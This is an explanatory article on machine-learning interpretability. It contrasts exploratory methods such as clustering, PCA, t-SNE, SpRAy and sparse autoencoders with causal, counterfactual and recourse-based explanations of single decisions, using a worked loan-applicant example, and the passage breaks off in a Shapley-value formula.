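# Describing structure in data and explaining individual model decisions causally

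## Structure in data and reasons for a decision

Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the study of how people can understand machine-learning models and their outputs. Part of the field describes structure in data. Clustering groups items so that those in the same group are more alike, by a chosen measure, than those in different groups. Dimensionality reduction replaces the many numbers that describe each item with a few, often two, so that an analyst can plot the items. Analysts use both methods on raw data and on the numbers a model computes while producing an output.

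Another part of the field tries to explain single decisions, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant or why a chatbot refused a request. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* uses Tim Miller's definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and keeps the word "explanation" for individual predictions. Causes are harder to find than patterns. For example, whether a postcode caused a refusal depends on what the model would have done with a different postcode, and no description of how the data fall into groups includes that.

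### Eight loan applicants

Suppose eight people apply for a loan. The lender records each applicant's income, debt and postcode, which is either A or B, and codes A as 0 and B as 10 so that a computer can treat the postcodes as numbers. The last two columns show the decisions of two candidate models.

| Postcode | Income | Debt | Income minus debt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Ana) | 5 | 4 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
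| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | approve | approve |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | approve | approve |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | approve | approve |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | approve | approve |

A clustering algorithm that looks for two groups in the postcode, income and debt columns separates people by postcode. People in different postcodes are at least 10 units apart, while those in the same postcode are at most about 4.2 apart. The groups also match the decisions exactly, since the model refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. This match alone doesn't show that the model refuses people because of where they live.

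The lender may be using Model 2, which approves anyone in postcode B and doesn't use income or debt, or Model 1, which approves anyone whose income minus debt is at least 2 and doesn't use postcode. The two models agree on all eight applicants, so no analysis of this table can show which one the lender is using. Adding a thousand more applicants on whom the models also agree would not help.

Changing something does help. Take Ana's application, leave her income and debt as they are, and enter postcode B. Model 1 still refuses her and Model 2 approves her. (This settles the matter only between these two. A third rule, which demanded both a margin of 2 and a B postcode, would fit the table equally well and would also refuse Ana after the move.)

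Clustering the applicants is an *exploratory method*, a way of looking for patterns in data without a prior hypothesis. Entering a new postcode for Ana is an *intervention*, which means setting something to a chosen value, leaving everything that is not downstream of it unchanged, and observing the output. An intervention can set an input feature, as here, or an *activation*, which is a number (or list of numbers) that a network computes internally while processing an input. If Model 1 first computes h = income − debt and then compares h with 2, h is an activation. Ana's h is 1, and setting it to 4 without changing her application makes Model 1 approve her.

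A *counterfactual* is what the output would have been for the same case if a specified factor had been different. For example, "The model would have approved Ana if she had given postcode B" is true of Model 2 and false of Model 1.

The *contrast case* is the alternative that someone wants the decision explained against. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) gives the example of asking why John's loan application succeeded when Sarah's did not. The choice of contrast affects the answer. Comparing Ana with the approved applicant who has an income of 5 and a debt of 1 gives her debt as the answer under Model 1, because her income is also 5. Comparing her refusal with an approval of her own application shows that either one unit less debt or one unit more income would have been enough.

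Explanations also differ in what they explain. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is causal inference under another name, sorts methods by whether they address the data ("What?"), the model ("How?") or a decision ("Why (not)?"). It places clustering and the mapping techniques PCA and t-SNE under data. In the lender example, "applicants form two clumps, one per postcode" describes the data, "the model requires a margin of 2" describes the model in general, and "the model refused Ana because her debt left a margin of only 1" explains one decision. The statement about clumps is true whichever model the lender uses, so it cannot explain the refusal. The model's general rule does yield the explanation for Ana, but only because the rule fits on one line, and nobody has such a rule for a large neural network.

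### Pearl's three levels

The standard way to separate such questions comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges questions in a three-level hierarchy.

| Level | Notation | Pearl's example | A question about the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
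| Association (seeing) | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Does the model refuse people in A more often than people in B? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? | If someone entered B on every application, how many would the model approve? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Ana gave postcode A and got a refusal. Would the model have approved her had she given B? |

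P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X happens to be x. The *do* means that someone has set X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. The last expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

The same notation applies to activations inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the causal claims of interpretability research, contrast p(y | h), where an analyst reads an activation h and predicts the output from it, with p(y | do(h)), where the analyst overwrites h and runs the rest of the computation. The two probabilities can differ because an activation can predict the output perfectly without affecting it. Suppose both of the lender's models compute h = income − debt, but Model 2 never uses the result and decides by postcode. In both models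 h is 4 for every approved applicant and 1 for every refused one, so p(approve | h = 4) is 1, compared with an overall approval rate of one half. If the analyst sets h to 4 for all eight applicants, Model 1 approves all of them, so p(approve | do(h = 4)) is 1. Model 2 approves the same four as before, so its p(approve | do(h = 4)) is one half.

### Why evidence at one level does not settle the next

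Pearl illustrates the step from seeing to doing with a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot predict this from past sales data alone, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose before under other conditions.

The error can reverse the sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug appears to help. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone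 were given it, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The patients who took it did better because doctors had mainly chosen people it helps.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is normal. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that if someone drew a causal system at random from any smooth distribution over such systems, there would be zero probability that the facts at one level determined all the facts at the level above. They add that causal inference remains possible. It requires assumptions about the underlying mechanisms as well as data, and a larger dataset of the same kind does not supply those assumptions.

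Experiments usually show average effects, so explaining one individual's outcome requires going from interventions to counterfactuals. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also distinguishes interventions, which describe effects across a population, from counterfactuals, which describe one individual. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a randomised trial in which a treatment makes no difference to the survival rate, and a patient who took the treatment and died. The trial can't show whether the treatment killed this patient. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment. That fits a population in which the treatment does nothing, where the patient would have died anyway. It fits equally well a population in which the treatment saves one half and kills the other, where the patient would have lived without it. A larger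 trial would not distinguish between the two, because nobody can both take the treatment and not take it.

Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for a model than for a patient. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), with no further randomness inside, so the input and the intervention determine every activation and the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same framing. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal fact from them. Rerunning Ana's application with postcode B therefore answers the counterfactual question about Ana, provided that any random element, such as the sampling of a chatbot's words, stays the same in both runs.

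Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They say such claims need a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed, which overwriting activations does not provide by itself. This seems too strict when the claim is about a named number inside a deterministic network on a recorded input, because the input and the weights already determine everything else. Their objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept ("had the model not taken the request to be harmful"), because someone then has to show that the number represents the concept.

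Researchers often word their findings as stronger causal claims than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If an activation predicts refusal, an analyst may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activation changes how often the model refuses, the analyst may say so for the conditions tested, but may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them and found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if one excuses phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit". The estimate is rough because language models did the coding, humans checked only part of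 it, and agreement between the coders was moderate. Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not mean the underlying results are wrong.

### Causes of an output and causes in the world

Suppose that the lender does run Model 2, and that where people live has no bearing on whether they repay. Ana's postcode still caused her refusal, because the model would have approved her if it had been B. Her debt may well affect her chances of repaying, but it played no part in the decision. These claims are consistent because some are about how a computer program decides and others are about whether borrowers repay. A correct account of why the model refused Ana can therefore consist entirely of bad reasons, and exposing them is one of the main uses of such an account.

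Karimi distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world. Under this distinction, the question of why most successful applicants are male concerns the world, while the question of which features carry weight concerns the predictive model.

Methods that score input features can shift from explaining a model's decision to describing structure in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a prediction among its input features. The calculation requires the model's average output when only some features are known, which can be computed in two ways. The observational way averages over people who have the known values. The interventional way sets those values and lets the other features vary as they do in the whole population. For Model 1, which ignores postcodes,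 the results differ. Among people in postcode B the approval rate is 1, so the observational version attributes part of the decision to the postcode. Setting everyone's postcode to B leaves the approval rate at one half, so the interventional version gives the postcode a score of zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. A different one worked better in each of their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery. That seems correct, because someone contesting a refusal needs to know what the lender's program responded to, whereas a biologist usually cares more about the organism than the program. *FADO* (2026) addresses the biologist's question and proposes ranking features by what would happen to the real outcome if someone manipulated them. It uses five small simulated systems to show how this ranking can differ from one based on usefulness for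 prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that most feature scores measure association relative to a chosen reference population, and that reading them as the effect of changing a feature is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

The question "what if Ana lived in B?" can mean two things. Typing B into her application changes one entry, while actually moving there might also change her rent, job and income. If the move raised her income from 5 to 6, her margin would reach 2 and Model 1 would approve her, although it does not use postcodes. Editing the form is the right experiment for finding out why the model refused the application Ana submitted, but not for advising her on whether to move.

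## The case for looking for structure first

Researchers who favour looking for structure first point out that nobody can test a cause they haven't thought of. Someone who changes the postcode on Ana's loan form already suspects that it matters. The form has three entries, so if each has one alternative value, an analyst can try every combination of changes in seven experiments. A form with 30 entries would allow more than a billion combinations, and a photograph or a page of text doesn't come with a list of entries to change.

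Examining cases one at a time can also miss a pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model can rely on an irrelevant feature while the explanations of many of its decisions look sound, because not every input contains that feature. If one input in five contains it, an analyst who examines five inputs at random has about a one in three chance of missing it. An analyst who finds it may take it for an oddity. Among thousands of inputs, the same feature appears hundreds of times, and a method that groups similar cases can put those inputs together.

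### What PCA, k-means, t-SNE and UMAP compute

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. It subtracts each column's average and finds the weighted sum of the columns that has the largest variance, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Next it finds the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. An analyst who wants a two-dimensional plot keeps the first two directions. For the eight loan applicants, the first direction gives postcode a weight of 0.98, income 0.09 and debt −0.20, and it accounts for 91% of the variance. The second accounts for the rest, because postcode and income together determine debt in this table.

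The k-means algorithm sorts items into k groups, a number the user chooses, whether or not the data contain distinct groups. It places k centres, often on randomly chosen items, and assigns every item to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its items and reassigns the items, repeating until no item changes group. This reduces the total squared distance between items and their centres, but it can stop before finding the best grouping, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

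Both methods depend on the units. The lender coded postcode B as 10. Splitting the applicants by postcode then gives a total squared distance of 20, while splitting them into the four with the highest income plus debt and the four with the lowest gives 214, so the best two groups are the postcodes. Coding B as 1 would leave the applicants and the model unchanged, but the totals would become 20 and 16. The best two groups would then each contain two people from each postcode and would no longer match the decisions. The first PCA direction would also change, to mostly debt and income.

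PCA can only project the data, as a lamp casts a shadow. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) can bend and stretch them to keep neighbours together. It works in three steps:

1. For each item i, it converts distances into neighbour probabilities, so that item j gets a probability proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²). It sets the width σᵢ separately for each item, so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, known as the perplexity. Averaging the two directions for each pair, and rescaling, gives pᵢⱼ.
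2. It places the items on a plane and computes a second set of probabilities qᵢⱼ there, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).
3. It moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This sum penalises a map heavily for putting close neighbours far apart and only lightly for putting distant items close together. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has a similar aim. It links each item to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the items on a plane by pulling linked items together and pushing randomly chosen items apart.

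| Method | What the result preserves | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much of the overall variance as a flat projection can | Units of each column, number of directions |
| k-means | Which centre each item is nearest to | Units, number of groups, starting centres |
| t-SNE | Which items are close neighbours | Distance measure, perplexity, starting positions |
| UMAP | Which items are close neighbours | Distance measure, number of neighbours, minimum spacing on the map |

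The gap between two clumps on a t-SNE or UMAP map is a poor guide to how different they are. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP separated groups more sharply but tended to break the largest group into several pieces, while t-SNE gave smoother maps with less definite borders. They recommend making several maps with different settings and examining them together.

### The horse classifier

An analyst can apply these methods to explanations of a model's decisions as well as to raw data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), after making a discovery by hand. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

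They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

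Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed heatmaps for individual photographs using *layer-wise relevance propagation*. The method takes the model's output, such as its score for "horse", and divides it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, in the same way, layer by layer down to the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. In symbols, Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

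The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph carried a small source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the dataset and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online picture library. They write that the benchmark's users had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

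They then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The classifier had correctly found no horse in the original, but it put the edited picture in the "horse" class.

Computing the heatmaps and inspecting the dataset were exploratory steps, and the edits were interventions. A heatmap divides up the score the model gave a picture, but it doesn't show what the score would have been for a different picture, as the edits do. Erasing the tag and adding it to a car are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Erasing a tag might leave a smudge that changes a classifier's score for unrelated reasons, but a smudge would not explain why adding the tag to a car produced a "horse", or why the erasure did not affect the network.

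### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Examining heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), has four steps.

1. **Relevance maps.** Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class, such as all the horses in the test set.
2. **Downsizing.** Add up the relevance within the cells of a coarse grid, so that each map becomes 20 × 20 numbers. This gives all the maps the same shape and reduces noise. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
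3. **Spectral clustering.** Link each map to its most similar neighbours, about log n of them for n maps. Record the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and form the matrix L = D − W, where D lists how many links each map has. (The study uses a rescaled version of L so that classes of different sizes are comparable.) The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of separate pieces in the network of links.
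4. **Choice of clusters by eigengap.** Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Sort them from smallest to largest and find the first big jump, the *eigengap*. The number of eigenvalues before it suggests how many groups there are.

The loan example shows why step 3 works. If an analyst links each of the eight applicants to the two most similar to them, no link joins applicants from different postcodes, and exactly two eigenvalues are zero.

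The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps showed clear gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies behind the clusters, in which the classifier relied on different features: a horse with its rider, a source tag in an upright photograph, a source tag in a wide photograph, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. When they clustered the photographs or the network's heatmaps instead, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the classifier's heatmaps. This supports clustering explanations instead of raw data when the question is about a model.

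Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check on the method. The aeroplane class provides stronger evidence. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had found nothing wrong with the neural network on aeroplanes, but SpRAy isolated a small cluster of aeroplane photographs with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue.

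They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than random colours did. On photographs of other things, plain strips at the top and bottom raised the aeroplane score more than strips at the sides. A cluster had led the researchers to a cause they hadn't considered, and they confirmed its effect on the output by intervening on the images.

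The evidence about hurdles is weaker because it comes from heatmaps and recognition rates instead of edits like those for the tag and the padding. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles. In the heatmaps, the network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees, while the other classifier's was on the hurdle. It is plausible, then, that only the other classifier relied on hurdles. The network may have responded to the horse's pose, which tends to look tall and narrow in these pictures because photographers often catch a jumping horse head-on.

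### How well the method holds up

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a harder test. They built datasets in which an irrelevant feature almost always accompanied one of the classes, trained a network on each, and checked whether SpRAy could sort the images by that feature. The features included background brightness behind a coloured square, the opacity of a watermark on a celebrity's face, the colour cast that different hospitals leave on tissue images, and a person's gender in a hair-colour task. They also used one unaltered medical dataset, in which the size of an ovarian follicle correlates with its stage of growth. The constructed datasets had only 1,000 images each for training and validation, with as few as 10 that broke the pattern.

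SpRAy produced labels good enough to use throughout for five of the nine dataset versions. The labels were almost perfect for background brightness, but Delzer and Bender could not derive reliable ones for gender. In one watermark dataset, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group that actually had 10 members, and only a fifth of those assignments were correct.

Even the successes needed a lot of human judgement. Automatic clustering "almost never produced usable labels", so the researchers drew boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They also had to search for the right network layer to take relevance scores from. A middle layer worked better than a late one for background brightness, but a late layer was best for most other features. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the irrelevant feature could have reproduced some of their clusters. This is a serious problem because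 the method is meant to find causes nobody has thought of.

An auditor with no particular feature in mind might have counted two of the failures as discoveries. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of some of them, and in the hair-colour task it grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender considered these distractions because they were looking for hospital and gender. The study did not test whether the networks' decisions depended on the bar or the background.

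The study also compared ways of repairing the models. It measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and irrelevant feature and averaged the results, so that a model could not score well on the common combinations alone. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent method, coming first on six of the nine datasets. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the model's decision flips, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and retrains the model on the images where it has not. On one dataset of coloured squares, this raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. The method needs no labels from SpRAy, but it needs a reliable teacher, which in these experiments was a second model trained on balanced data. Most repair methods that depend on group labels performed worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

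### Sparse autoencoders as a way to find unknown concepts

Heatmaps show where the relevance lies in an image, but they are less useful when the relevant thing is an idea spread across a text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training reduces the error ‖x̂ − x‖² while keeping most of z at zero, either by penalizing the size of z or by keeping only its K largest values.

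PCA solves a related problem. It gives the smallest reconstruction error possible when the encoder and decoder are linear and there are fewer features than original numbers. A sparse autoencoder usually has more features than original numbers but uses only a few for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept. To name a feature, they commonly show a language model some texts where the feature's value is high and others where it is low, and ask what the high-value texts have in common.

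By 2025 the reputation of sparse autoencoders had suffered. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large evaluations. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained small classifiers to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting them. Prompting and further training also worked better than sparse autoencoders for making a model talk about a chosen concept. After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give this research a lower priority.

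Peng and colleagues respond that all these tasks start from a concept someone has already specified. A sparse autoencoder is at a disadvantage on such tasks because it computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain more information about the concept than the activations do. It has an advantage when nobody knows which concept matters, since it supplies a long but manageable list of candidates.

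Peng and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the raw representations, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, before it wrote the word at the end of the second. In another example, the model added 36 and 59, and the active features included one for a units digit of 5 and one for sums of roughly 40 plus 50.

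An imperfect feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature for headlines about protests misses half of them. It would make a poor protest detector, but it can still suggest that protest affects engagement. Researchers can then check this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the feature again. This check establishes a correlation, which is on the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. Lindsey and colleagues went further in the rhyme example and used interventions to confirm what the features suggested.

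The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the negative results fairly well. The positive evidence varies in strength. The main study compared its method with rival ones, but the rhyme and addition examples are individual demonstrations, which don't show how often a similar search finds nothing or something false. Peng and colleagues also accept that sparse autoencoders may yet prove useful for known concepts, and cite newer studies with better results. Someone who mainly wants to control a model's behaviour could accept their whole argument and still give sparse autoencoders a low priority.

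### Exploring a news classifier

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) apply the idea to a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. At the layer they chose, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 768 numbers. Their sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which 8 can be active for any one token.

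Because 6,144 features are too many to inspect one by one, the tool SAEfarer ranks them by their relationship to the model's predictions and errors. A user might select the error "predicted business, actually science and technology". For each feature, the tool then computes the percentage of articles activating it on which the model made that error. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model made the error on 50 of them, the feature scores 25%. The user then reads example texts for the highest-ranked features to work out what the texts have in common. One feature is active on sports statistics and is associated with correct sports predictions.

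Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students who work on interpretability explore the tool freely for 30 minutes each. The students generally liked it and found the rankings helpful, but some questioned the quality of the features, a few of which had no clear meaning or did not respond to test sentences as expected. Some features with high error rates were active on articles where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, and the extracts on screen were too short for the students to judge whether the model or the article's label was wrong. This small study tested usability and did not measure whether people found true explanations.

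The rankings are associations. A feature for company names might be common in misclassified technology articles because it pushes the model towards "business", or because these articles mention companies and something else causes the error. Distinguishing between these explanations requires intervening on the text or the feature.

### What this implies for a single decision

Most of the students wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which SAEfarer did not offer. Such a list would describe the text in terms of the model's features and give an analyst a starting point. It would not show which features the prediction depended on, and supporters of looking for structure first need not claim that it would. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe an ideal explanation as one that extracts the whole causal chain from input to output, and say that no such explanation is available yet.

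Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplane result shows that even a pattern confirmed by experiment may not explain an individual decision. Changing the padding shifted the network's average aeroplane score, but most of the relevance in aeroplane photographs lay on the aeroplanes, and the researchers conclude that the network did not mainly depend on the border to recognise them. A photograph can therefore belong to the padding cluster even if the network would have classified it as an aeroplane with any other border. Testing this for a particular photograph requires replacing its border and running the network again.

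## The case for explaining a decision by changing its input

Replacing a photograph's border and running the network again is a small example of a general approach, whose supporters hold that explaining a decision means finding what would have had to be different to change it. Model 1 refused Ana because her income of 5 exceeded her debt of 4 by less than 2. It would have approved her if her debt had been one unit lower or her income one unit higher.

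Anyone who can submit forms and read the decisions can find out which changes to a form would change the decision, without seeing how the model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider this the approach's main advantage. Lenders want to protect trade secrets, and few applicants could use a description of a model's internals, since a person can hold about seven items in mind and leading networks by then already had more than ten million parameters. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

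### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter and colleagues define a *counterfactual explanation* as a statement that the model gave a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given a different, specified score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 but would have offered them the loan if they had earned £45,000. The explanation can describe a dependence that is unreasonable. For example, if someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it is not evidence of honesty.

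Many edits would reverse Ana's refusal, including an income of 500, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Write f for the model, x for the original input, x′ for the edited input and y′ for the desired output. They then solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and d measures how much the input has changed. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. This resembles training a network, except that the search changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. Different random starting points can lead to different explanations, and Wachter and colleagues think several of these will often help a person more than the closest one alone.

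They suggest the distance d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Among the eight applicants, it is 1 for income, 1 for debt and 5 for postcode. Ana's one-unit edits are therefore each a distance of 1, and changing her postcode is a distance of 10/5 = 2. If the lender had coded postcode B as 1 instead of 10, the deviation would be 0.5 and the distance would still be 2, so the coding has no effect here, although it determined the best k-means clusters.

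The choice of distance affects which changes an explanation proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7. With the formula above, every student's grade average stayed the same, and that student's exam score changed from 18.3 to 34.9. This formula tends to change only a few features, which makes the changes easier to explain.

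For both Black students in the example, the explanation also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that when an explanation leaves a feature unchanged, this doesn't show that the model ignored it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a margin of at least 2 or a B postcode. Ana's smallest edit is still one unit of debt or income, because changing her postcode counts as an edit twice as large. Yet changing her postcode alone would also have reversed the refusal.

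The smallest edit that changes a decision does not always explain it. The smallest edit that stops a classifier from recognising a horse may be a scatter of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. That would be a true counterfactual about the network, but it would not show which part of the picture mattered. Some methods therefore require the edited input to be plausible, for example by keeping it close to real cases, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera note in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). This requirement weakens the claim that access to the model's outputs is enough, because meeting it also requires knowing what real cases look like. The search that Wachter and colleagues use also needs the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have, though genetic algorithms can search with outputs alone.

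### From explanation to advice

Wachter and colleagues leave out any causal model of the applicant's life because they want people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. They also think accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to lay people.

This is reasonable when the aim is to understand a refusal, but it can produce bad advice. Suppose Ana takes a job that raises her income by one unit but requires a car, and she borrows one unit to buy it. Her margin is still 1, so Model 1 refuses her again.

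*Algorithmic recourse* means giving people actions that would get them a better decision. Karimi and colleagues describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender's threshold is $225,000 for salary plus five times the balance, and this applicant has $200,000. The closest edit raises the balance to $30,000. But suppose that people in this example save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues then work out the effect of a pay rise in three steps, which they take from Pearl:

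1. **Abduction.** Find what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 more than the savings rule predicts.
2. **Action.** Set the salary to $85,000.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A $10,000 pay rise is therefore enough, whereas changing only the salary entry would require adding $25,000. Karimi and colleagues measure the effort an action takes by dividing each deliberate change by the range of that feature. By this measure, the pay rise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

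Their method searches for the action that would lead to an approval with the least effort, instead of the approved form closest to the person's own. They prove that making the changes in that closest form is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on other features. For instance, a farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill to match a more productive one also makes it colder, which may cancel the benefit. The method also separates features that nobody can change, such as race, from those that change only through other things, such as a credit score.

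Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. The model classed a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 as risky. The closest-edit advice was to wait six years, while their method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. For 50 rejected people, closest-edit advice required on average 39% more effort under one model and 65% more under another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal equations they estimated by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

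The need for a causal model is a serious practical limit. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. It also describes a weaker method that requires only knowledge of which features affect which, and finds actions with a high probability of success.

Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the older explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", because those explanations ignore the consequences of acting. But "counterfactual" seems right for questions about the program, because editing one entry on a form doesn't change the others.

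### Shapley values and absent features

An edit that reverses a decision doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it. Shapley values are an attempt to measure this. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Model 1's average output over the eight applicants is 0.5 and Ana's is 0, which leaves −0.5 to divide among her three features. The method reveals her features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected output. The order affects the result, so the method averages over all six orders. In symbols, the value of feature i is

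φᵢ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

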